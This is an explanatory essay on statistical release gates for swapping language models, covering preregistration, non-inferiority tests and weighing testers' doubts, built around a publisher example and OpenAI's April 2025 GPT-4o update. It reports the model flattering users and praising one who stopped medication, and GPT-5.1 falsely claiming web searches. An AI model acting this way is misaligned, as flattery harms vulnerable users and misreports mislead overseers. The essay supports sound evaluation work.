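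The publisher's preference test has the same weakness. If half the prompts are summaries and half are letters, the team could compare the models on all the prompts, only the summaries, or only the letters. If it chooses whichever result looks most striking, its chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models rises from 5 percent to about 11 percent, even if it calculates only one p-value.

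*The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes predictions from "postdictions", which are explanations built from results already seen. People easily confuse the two because, once they know an outcome, they tend to believe they would have expected it. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering a study, which means committing to an analysis plan before they know the results. A dated gate does the same for a model release, and it guards against faulty memory as well as dishonesty.

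When Nosek and colleagues wrote, most of the evidence that preregistration makes research more reliable was indirect. They cite a sharp fall in positive results after researchers had to register the main outcomes of certain clinical trials, but say there were too few experiments to prove a benefit. Gelman and Loken describe a case from Nosek's own work, in which he and two colleagues found a large, statistically significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement. They then repeated the study with a fixed plan and a sample that, by their estimate, had a 99 percent chance of confirming the link, and got a p-value of 0.59.

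Anyone testing language models can also search through prompts and settings until a result appears. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) gave models two tasks with known answers. In one, the models had to say whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of instructions and settings, and counted one as misleading if it moved the result at least 3 percentage points towards a false conclusion. They then registered their plan and waited for the next suitable model. Only one of the seven combinations that were misleading with the previous model was also misleading with the new one. Seven is a small sample, but across 20 models the false result also disappeared about 73 percent of the time. Waiting for a new model therefore reduces the problem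 but does not eliminate it.

### Does a fixed plan stop a team from learning?

Gelman and Loken don't recommend preregistration for all research. They study elections and public opinion, and say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at the data. They don't want "demands of statistical purity to strait-jacket our science". Similarly, the publisher could discover from the outputs that the candidate invents quotations, a fault nobody had thought to test for.

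*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration can't guarantee sound statistics, that research without it isn't necessarily unsound, and that a strict plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis. A review of 16 preregistered psychology papers also found that researchers often departed from their plans.

Nosek and colleagues would let researchers explore their data freely, provided they label the results as exploratory and test any discovery on new data. A team can keep data for that test by sealing part of it until they have explored the rest. For example, the publisher could collect 1,200 summary requests and seal 600. If the candidate invents quotations in the unsealed 600, the team can write a gate for that fault and test it on the sealed ones. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out that researchers can preregister exploratory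 work too, by writing down how they will prepare and analyse the data.

This is a good answer when new data are easy to collect. Gelman and Loken suggest following an exploratory experiment with a preregistered one in fields such as psychology. Researchers can't rerun an election, but a publisher can generate 600 more summaries in an afternoon. The other criticism still holds, because setting a gate in advance doesn't make it sensible. A gate of "no errors in ten summaries" is weak whenever the team sets it, because ten clean summaries are little evidence that errors are rare.

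### How can a team amend a gate openly?

Plans often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to study 100 infants but can recruit only 60, some of whom fall asleep. She can record a change of plan without weakening the test if she hasn't seen the results. Otherwise, she should report what she changed and why, so that others can judge how much the change matters.

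A team that replaces a faulty gate should keep the old one on file beside the new one. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026), software calculates a digital fingerprint of the file containing the pass criteria, so even a one-character change is detectable. If a criterion proves faulty, Zhang issues a new version with its own fingerprint, leaves the original in place and flags the change in any results that depend on it. In a small office, emailing the criteria to everyone involved would serve much the same purpose.

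Researchers differ on how much a change to the plan should weaken a result. Under the plan for a study in *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), any recorded deviation would reduce every confirmatory claim to "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper presents those claims as descriptive only.

*IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models withhold medical information, instead lists the planned and actual analyses side by side. The plan was to average scores by scenario and leave out empty answers, but the final analysis scored answers individually and gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a harm score of 4. Under the original plan, five of the six models met the criterion and GPT-5.2 didn't, so readers can see which conclusion depends on the change. The list also includes a planned check that the researchers never ran.

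The publisher's amendment note should give the old and new wording, the reason, the date, who had seen which results, and whether the candidate passes under each version. If the candidate passes only under the new version, the team should test it again on fresh items.

### How does a team show that a candidate is no worse?

The three gates in the table have fixed limits. Other gates compare the candidate with the incumbent. A publisher might accept slightly lower accuracy from a candidate that costs half as much, but it needs to decide how much lower, and that limit is the tolerance for a non-inferiority test.

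Suppose staff also ask the model questions about manuscripts, such as which chapter a character dies in. Last year the incumbent answered 82 percent of 1,000 questions correctly. The candidate now answers 81 percent of 1,000 different questions correctly, and the tolerance is 2 points. The observed loss of 1 point is within the tolerance, but it is only an estimate. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the true loss is

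0.01 + 1.645 × √(0.82 × 0.18/1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19/1,000) ≈ 0.039

The loss could plausibly be as large as 3.9 points, so the candidate fails the gate.

A different rule would reject the candidate only if the test shows that it is worse by more than 2 points. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, because a candidate would pass whenever the test was inconclusive. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated both rules and a third based only on the observed loss. The candidate's true loss was 2.2 points, just outside a tolerance of 2, and each test had 512 items. In a second version, they tested 32 categories, such as different languages, and the candidate was too weak in just one.

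| Rule for release | Publisher's candidate | Wrongly released, 1 category | Wrongly released, 32 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed loss is within tolerance | Passes | 41% | 41% |
| No proof that the loss exceeds tolerance | Passes | 93% | 99.7% |
| Proof that the loss is within tolerance | Fails | 2.9% | 2.6% |

The simulated candidate was barely outside the tolerance, so most of these mistakes would have done little damage. But the second rule also works badly for larger losses, and it is easier to pass with a smaller test. If the publisher's candidate were really 4 points worse, it would pass this rule about 70 percent of the time after 1,000 questions per model and 90 percent after 100.

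Proving non-inferiority takes a lot of data. With 1,000 questions per model, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would pass only 31 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the accuracy of both models and δ is the tolerance. With p at 0.815 and δ at 0.02, that is about 4,700.

The publisher can usually use fewer questions by giving both models the same ones. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the comparison. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so they usually disagree in this way on fewer than the roughly 30 percent of questions expected if their mistakes were unrelated. At 30 percent, pairing would save nothing, but at 10 percent, about 1,550 questions are enough. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared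 Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims about which model ranked higher held up only in an analysis that used the pairing and corrected for the number of comparisons.

Ten questions about one manuscript may provide much less evidence than ten about different manuscripts, because confusing two characters could cause a model to get all ten wrong. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) gives a version of the non-inferiority test that accounts for such clusters of related questions.

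Zhang, Wu and Qian also tried their strict rule on small networks that read handwritten digits. The tolerance was 3 points, but they had only 35 to 37 test images for each digit. The rule rejected every candidate, including some that were slightly more accurate than the incumbent on average. Before adopting a gate, the team has to check that a good candidate could realistically pass it.

The tolerance also has to be justified. A loss of 2 points means 20 more wrong answers per 1,000 questions, and the publisher can ask whether the savings are worth it. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) instead used 2 points because that was the smallest margin its 2,000-item test could show. That ensures a usable test, but it doesn't establish that anyone would accept the loss. A difference can also be real and still acceptable. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a gap of 10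 points between languages. Four models had statistically detectable gaps, but none was larger than 4.8 points.

### What happens when every gate must pass?

A team with several mandatory gates normally releases a candidate only if it passes all of them. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Berger's *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling* studies the rule for products that must meet several standards.

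Because a candidate must pass every gate, researchers don't need to make each test stricter to limit false positives, as they usually would when running many tests. A candidate that is unacceptable in even one respect can be accepted only if it passes that gate by luck, which happens at most 5 percent of the time at the usual significance level. Adding more gates can only lower that chance. Medical researchers use the same "all-or-none" rule when a treatment must improve several outcomes, and *The impact of allocation bias on test decisions in clinical trials* confirms that the rule needs no adjustment.

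Good candidates bear the cost. If a good candidate has a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent gates, its chance of passing them all is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A medical trial that must succeed on two independent outcomes, each with 80 percent power, has only 64 percent power overall, according to *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*. To give a good candidate a 90 percent chance of passing all five gates, the publisher needs about a 98 percent chance at each, which takes roughly 60 percent more items per gate than a 90 percent chance at each. If candidates that do well on one gate tend to do well on the others, the overall chance without the extra items is between 59 and 90 percent.

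A team can let a model fail some tests when several tests are imperfect measures of the same requirement. In *The Price of Correlated Tests*, Pollanen (2026) calculated the effect for a developer with 100 bad models for every good one, where each test passes 30 percent of bad models and fails 5 percent of good ones. If the tests err independently, requiring at least 15 passes out of 20 would reject almost no good models, and more than 99 percent of the models that passed would be good. Requiring all 20 passes would reject 64 percent of the good models and add very little safety.

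If the tests' errors are correlated, this leniency disappears. With a correlation of 0.3, only 86 percent of the models that pass all 20 tests are good. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer would need 5,182 tests to reach 99 percent, and would reject more than nine out of ten good models. A publisher comparing one or two established models has far better odds than 100 to 1, so it needs far fewer tests. Pollanen also warns against using such a rule to waive mandatory requirements. A candidate that reveals private data is unacceptable even if it passes the cost gate.

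### How do gates fail?

A candidate may have seen the test items in training. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a sealed exam, in which developers submit a fixed version of their model before anyone outside the organising team sees the tasks. The publisher can do something similar by fixing the candidate's version and instructions before drawing test requests from the log.

Optimizing for the measure can also make a model worse in ways the measure doesn't capture. A summary that mentions no dates can't contain a wrong one, so a team that adjusts the candidate to reduce factual errors may end up with vague summaries. The error count would fall, but the editor would like the summaries less.

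Improving one measured quality can worsen another, so the publisher should rerun all the gates after any change to the candidate's instructions. When Commey added generic rules to the prompts for Qwen 2.5, a small model, the model passed 9 of 30 test cases on a task that required citing sources, down from 26. Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable candidate will pass. When Zhang, Wu and Qian tested 100 unacceptable candidates without correcting for the number of attempts, at least one passed in 97.5 percent of simulations.

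A team can also choose a threshold it knows the candidate will pass. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed programming models with a tolerance of 3 points, and states that the researchers chose this tolerance after seeing the data. For two of the model sizes, one statistical test gave a p-value of 0.051 and another gave 0.041. Whether those models met the usual 0.05 standard therefore depended on the test, which is a good reason to choose both the test and the tolerance in advance.

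Writing the threshold down first isn't enough if the team already knows roughly how the candidate will score. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) used fixed rules to turn its development results into 13 predictions, then ran the final test once. Nine predictions were correct. The four misses are reassuring because they show that the predictions were specific enough to be wrong. The publisher could ask someone with no stake in the candidate to set the threshold based on how serious an error would be, without seeing any trial outputs.

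An easy test, like a generous threshold, can make a gate too easy to pass. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, recommends setting thresholds before running a test and explaining what a given score would show. A model that fails a very easy test probably lacks the ability, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has the ability. If the 600 summary requests are all for simple picture books, the candidate could pass even if it summarizes long novels badly.

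Small losses in accuracy can add up over successive replacements. If each new model is allowed to be 2 points less accurate than the one before, the fifth replacement could be 10 points less accurate than the original. The publisher can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with the original model, using the same limit on total loss each time.

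## What decides when preference and gates disagree?

The publisher's candidate may pass every gate without the editor preferring it, or the editor may prefer it even though it makes nine factual errors and the gate allows only six. The publisher should choose a rule for these cases before any results are in.

### Four ways to combine the evidence

One option is to apply the gates first, reject any candidate that fails, and use blinded preference to choose the best of the remaining models, including the incumbent. This assumes that the gates cover every fault serious enough to stop a release. If they don't, a candidate with an unmeasured fault can win the preference test. The rule also rejects some good candidates that fail a gate by chance.

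Alternatively, preference can act as a veto. A candidate that passes the gates goes ahead unless the judge clearly prefers the incumbent. This suits a candidate with some other advantage, such as a lower price, but it allows quality to decline. If a veto requires the incumbent to win 32 of 48 comparisons, a candidate with a true win rate of 45 percent would avoid the veto 93 percent of the time.

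A weighted score adds everything up. The publisher might use

S = (W − 50) + 3 × (6 − E)

where W is the candidate's win rate in percent and E is its number of factual errors in 600 summaries, and release any candidate that scores above zero. This assumes that every fault has a price. With a win rate of 80 percent, a candidate could make 15 errors and still be released. That may be tolerable for misspelt names, but no win rate makes up for revealing private data.

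The last option is to update the probability that the candidate is bad, meaning that the publisher would regret releasing it. Suppose that 10 percent of candidates are bad. Good ones pass the gates 90 percent of the time and bad ones 30 percent, and the editor prefers 60 percent of good ones and 40 percent of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds that the candidate is bad by the probability of that result for a bad candidate divided by its probability for a good one. A pass multiplies the odds by 30/90 and a fail by 70/10. The publisher releases the candidate if the final probability is below a limit, here 10 percent. This method produces a wrong answer that looks precise unless the percentages are roughly right and the results are independent for candidates of the same quality.

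The table applies the four rules to a candidate that makes either five errors (a pass) or nine (a fail), and either wins the decisive comparisons 30–18 or splits them evenly.

| Result | Gates first | Preference as veto | Weighted score | Probability of a bad candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates pass, candidate preferred 30–18 | Release | Release | 15.5: release | 2%: release |
| Gates pass, even split 24–24 | Keep incumbent | Release | 3.0: release | 5%: release |
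| Gates fail, candidate preferred 30–18 | Keep incumbent | Keep incumbent | 3.5: release | 34%: keep incumbent |
| Gates fail, even split 24–24 | Keep incumbent | Keep incumbent | −9.0: keep incumbent | 54%: keep incumbent |

The rules differ only in the two middle rows. For the publisher, putting the gates first makes the most sense, because an editor reading for style can easily miss a wrong date. A score is useful for things the publisher would trade against each other, such as price and length. But under all four rules, the publisher would release a candidate that passes its gates and wins the vote, even if it has a serious fault that neither the gates nor the voters detected.

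### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a model like that in April 2025, as an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI checked each new version. It ran offline tests on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, programming, chat and personality. Experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how much they used it.

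The April version combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The offline tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions, and it chose the numbers.

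The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and said that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed. It promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a launch, and to act on qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good.

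Current and former employees told New York Times reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*) that OpenAI made many versions of the update and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. It then tested those on users, who preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. This is close to the gates-first rule, because users chose among versions already selected for intelligence and safety.

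### Did the numbers overrule the people?

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a comment on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) says the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He argues that having so many measurements makes it easy to assume they cover everything.

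OpenAI made the wrong decision, but that doesn't show that teams should trust people over numbers, because the A/B tests measured human preference too. The conflict was between many ordinary users, who liked the model, and a few experienced testers, who had doubts.

The users were judging replies to their own messages, and flattery wins some extra votes even from strangers paid to compare models. Lambert repeats a point from John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that it matters whether the person judging an answer also wrote the prompt. When one person does both, sycophancy is likely. The publisher's editor judges descriptions of other people's books, so the models have little chance to flatter the editor.

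OpenAI's account also gives no rule for how many testers had to object, or to what, to stop a release. Some testers worried more about a change in tone and style than about sycophancy, and "slightly off" could describe many harmless changes. Lambert points out that odd models are common and that testers can convince themselves a model is good or bad.

Hindsight makes the testers' warning look stronger than it was. OpenAI discussed it publicly because the release went badly, and didn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers had doubts about most updates, their doubts about this one were hardly informative.

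The most obvious gap was that OpenAI had no gate for sycophancy. Its Model Spec, a published guide to how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. With a test and a threshold, OpenAI could have stopped the update without weighing anyone's feelings about it.

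The threshold would have had to be an absolute limit, because a gate that only required the new version to be no worse than the old one would have used a flawed model as its standard. OpenAI went back to its version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the late-March update was one of them.

OpenAI says its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. In that case, a written objection that someone had to answer might have helped more than a better test.

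### What has OpenAI said about hands-on testing since?

OpenAI soon began to measure sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and the main GPT-5 chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. OpenAI didn't publish a gate, meaning a score that would have stopped the release. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model can learn to satisfy a particular scoring method. The A/B figures are therefore somewhat more reassuring than the offline scores, because they come from real conversations. In October, OpenAI added further test sets, including one on emotional reliance, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*.

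It is harder to establish how much influence the testers now have. OpenAI had promised to give hands-on testing more weight, but Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) pointed out in July that nobody outside the company could verify its changes, and asked what its threshold for release had been. In the OpenAI Podcast's *Shaping Model Behavior in GPT-5.1* (2025), the host asked how the company measures progress in emotional intelligence, and Christina Kim, a research lead, described training reward models on signals from users. The same general kind of data contributed to the April failure, although OpenAI may now use it more carefully.

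In one case, hands-on testing led to a fix without stopping a release, which seems proportionate because the problem was only a silly metaphor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, a safety researcher who had come across a few asked colleagues to count them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent, but the overall number didn't seem alarming. The habit got worse in later models, and OpenAI eventually traced it to a training reward for a "nerdy" personality. Employees who tried GPT-5.5 in the programming tool Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

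OpenAI has also found a way to look for faults that nobody has written a gate for. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its researchers took past conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They preregistered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of bad behaviour. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. An automated search of the replies would have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser as a calculator while claiming to search the web. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI uses it alongside other tests, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

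### Should a person or a rule make the final decision?

The psychologist Paul Meehl took up this question in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as who would succeed in training or break parole. In nearly all of them, the formula did as well as the clinicians or better.

Later research has mostly supported him. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, and human judges did in only 6 to 16 percent. In 2013, Kuncel and colleagues examined hiring decisions in which a formula or an expert had combined the same kinds of information about applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated with later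 job performance at 0.44, and the experts' at 0.28.

Meehl distinguished between collecting evidence and combining it. People may be the best or only source of some evidence, and a formula can include their ratings. But people combine evidence inconsistently, as Goldberg's clinicians did. The team should therefore count both the editor's verdicts and a tester's doubts, but decide beforehand how much weight to give each.

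These findings don't transfer perfectly to choosing a language model. The formulas in the studies usually came from many past cases with known outcomes. A publisher that changes models once or twice a year will never have that many, so its weights will be educated guesses. Rough weights can still be useful, since the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that even formulas with equal weights often outperform experts. A missing input is more serious. A formula could not have accounted for sycophancy in April 2025 unless someone had entered the testers' concern or a sycophancy score.

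Meehl also described when to override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90 percent confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone then learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be sensible to ignore the formula, because a broken leg is easy to verify, clearly decisive, and too rare for the formula to include. But Meehl warned against overriding formulas often, because people tend to find too many such exceptions.

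A transcript of a bad reply might justify overriding an A/B test, but a feeling that the model is slightly off does not. Georgetown Law describes a user who reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." If a tester had produced that exchange before the release, OpenAI would have had good reason to stop the release whatever the A/B test showed.

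### When does a tester's unease count?

Most useful warnings are more specific than a vague feeling but less conclusive than a decisive transcript. A tester should be able to point to the outputs that prompted the concern, even if they can't explain it. The next step is to find out whether someone else notices the same thing without being told which model to suspect.

Suppose the editor writes that some descriptions "gush". The colleague takes 20 new descriptions from each model, removes the model names, shuffles the descriptions and asks a second editor to mark any that gush. If the second editor marks 11 from the candidate and 3 from the incumbent, a gap that large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. The publisher can then use the measured difference to decide how much gushing to accept.

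A confirmed difference isn't necessarily important. OpenAI's goblin count was accurate, but the habit was mostly harmless. A second editor might also miss a serious problem that appears only in long conversations. If the first tester can't give an example, the concern still justifies some checking, but a few days at most.

### How much should a warning change the decision?

Suppose that 10 percent of candidates have a serious fault that no gate measures. Testers flag 60 percent of these bad candidates and 15 percent of the good ones. These figures are assumptions, chosen to show the arithmetic. Out of 1,000 candidates, the results would be:

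| | Bad candidates | Good candidates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 765 | 805 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 195 flagged candidates, 60 are bad, so a flag raises the probability from 10 percent to

60 / 195 ≈ 31 percent

The chance that an unflagged candidate is bad is 40 out of 805, or about 5 percent. A flagged candidate is six times as likely to be bad, but it is still more likely to be good than bad.

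If two testers flag the candidate independently, the probability rises to 64 percent. If one flags it and the other doesn't, the probability is 17 percent. Testers who have discussed the model aren't independent. If the second repeats the first's opinion, the probability stays at 31 percent.

The result depends heavily on how often testers raise false alarms. If they flag 40 percent of good candidates instead of 15, a flag raises the probability only to 14 percent.

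Passing the gates counts against a flag only if the gates test for the suspected fault. In the earlier table, passing the gates and winning the vote reduced the probability of a bad candidate to about 2 percent, and a flag would raise that only to 9. But passing a mathematics test is no evidence that a model isn't sycophantic, so the probability of sycophancy should still start at 10 percent.

Winning an A/B test may count against the candidate. If sycophantic updates win 80 percent of such tests and other updates win 60 percent, a win multiplies the odds of sycophancy by 4/3. A win and a flag together raise the probability of sycophancy to about 37 percent.

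What to do about a 31 percent risk depends on the costs. Let D be the cost of delaying the release to investigate, and H the cost of releasing a bad model. If the investigation would reliably find the fault, the team should delay when

p × H > D

where p is the probability that the candidate is bad. Suppose that a week's delay costs the publisher 500 euros, and a bad release would cost 5,000 euros in corrections and reprints. With a flag, the expected harm is about 1,540 euros, so the publisher should wait. Without one, it is about 250 euros, so the publisher should go ahead. The 10 percent limit in the earlier table reflects the same costs, since 500 is a tenth of 5,000.

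A flag changes the decision only if the harm would be between about 3 and 20 times as bad as the delay. The team should release even a flagged candidate if the harm would be smaller than that, and investigate every candidate if it would be larger. The harm may well have been above that range for OpenAI. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a few more days with the old version would have done them little harm. On these assumptions, OpenAI needed a routine test for sycophancy more than it needed to give its testers' opinions more weight.

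An investigation that finds only half of all faults is worth half as much, so investigating a flag is justified only if the harm is at least 6.5 times as bad as the delay. A team that investigates every flag will delay about one candidate in five, and more than two thirds of those will turn out to be fine.

### What to write down about the human verdict

The publisher set and dated its gates before seeing any results, and it should do the same for the rule for interpreting the editor's verdict. Otherwise, people can call 30–18 a clear win or inconclusive depending on whether they like the candidate.

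The team should choose its question before collecting judgments, because "Which draft would you rather finish editing?" and "Which draft is more accurate?" can have different answers. The publisher also fixes the number of prompts at 60 in advance and states that it will leave ties out of the win rate and won't add prompts if the result is close.

The margin the candidate needs to win depends on how much trouble a switch would be. For 48 decisive comparisons, the table shows how often the candidate would win under a simple majority rule and under a rule that requires a statistically significant lead.

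| Candidate's true win rate | Wins at least 25 of 48 | Wins at least 32 of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 44% | 1.5% |
| 55% | 71% | 7% |
| 62.5% | 95% | 33% |

If switching takes little work and is easy to reverse, a majority is enough. The publisher would sometimes switch to an equally good model, which does no harm, and would only occasionally pick a noticeably worse one. If switching means retraining the staff and rewriting a hundred saved prompts, the stricter margin makes sense, even though it misses more real improvements. The candidate's 30–18 lead is a majority but falls short of the stricter margin. Either rule also needs a minimum number of decisive comparisons, perhaps 30, because a 6–4 lead with 50 ties doesn't justify switching.

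Finally, the publisher decides how to handle written objections. The editor can object to any output, with the text attached, before the colleague opens the key, so the model's name can't influence the objection. If the output came from the candidate, the publisher delays the release by up to three working days while a second editor checks samples without model names. If the second editor finds the same fault, the publisher sets a gate for it and releases the candidate only after it passes on fresh prompts. If not, the release goes ahead. An output that would be unacceptable even once, such as a libel, stops the release immediately.

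One person, named in advance, makes these decisions and records the reasons. The record should cover every objection and what happened afterwards, even when the model turned out well. After a dozen releases, the publisher could begin to replace the assumed 60 and 15 percent with its own rough figures.
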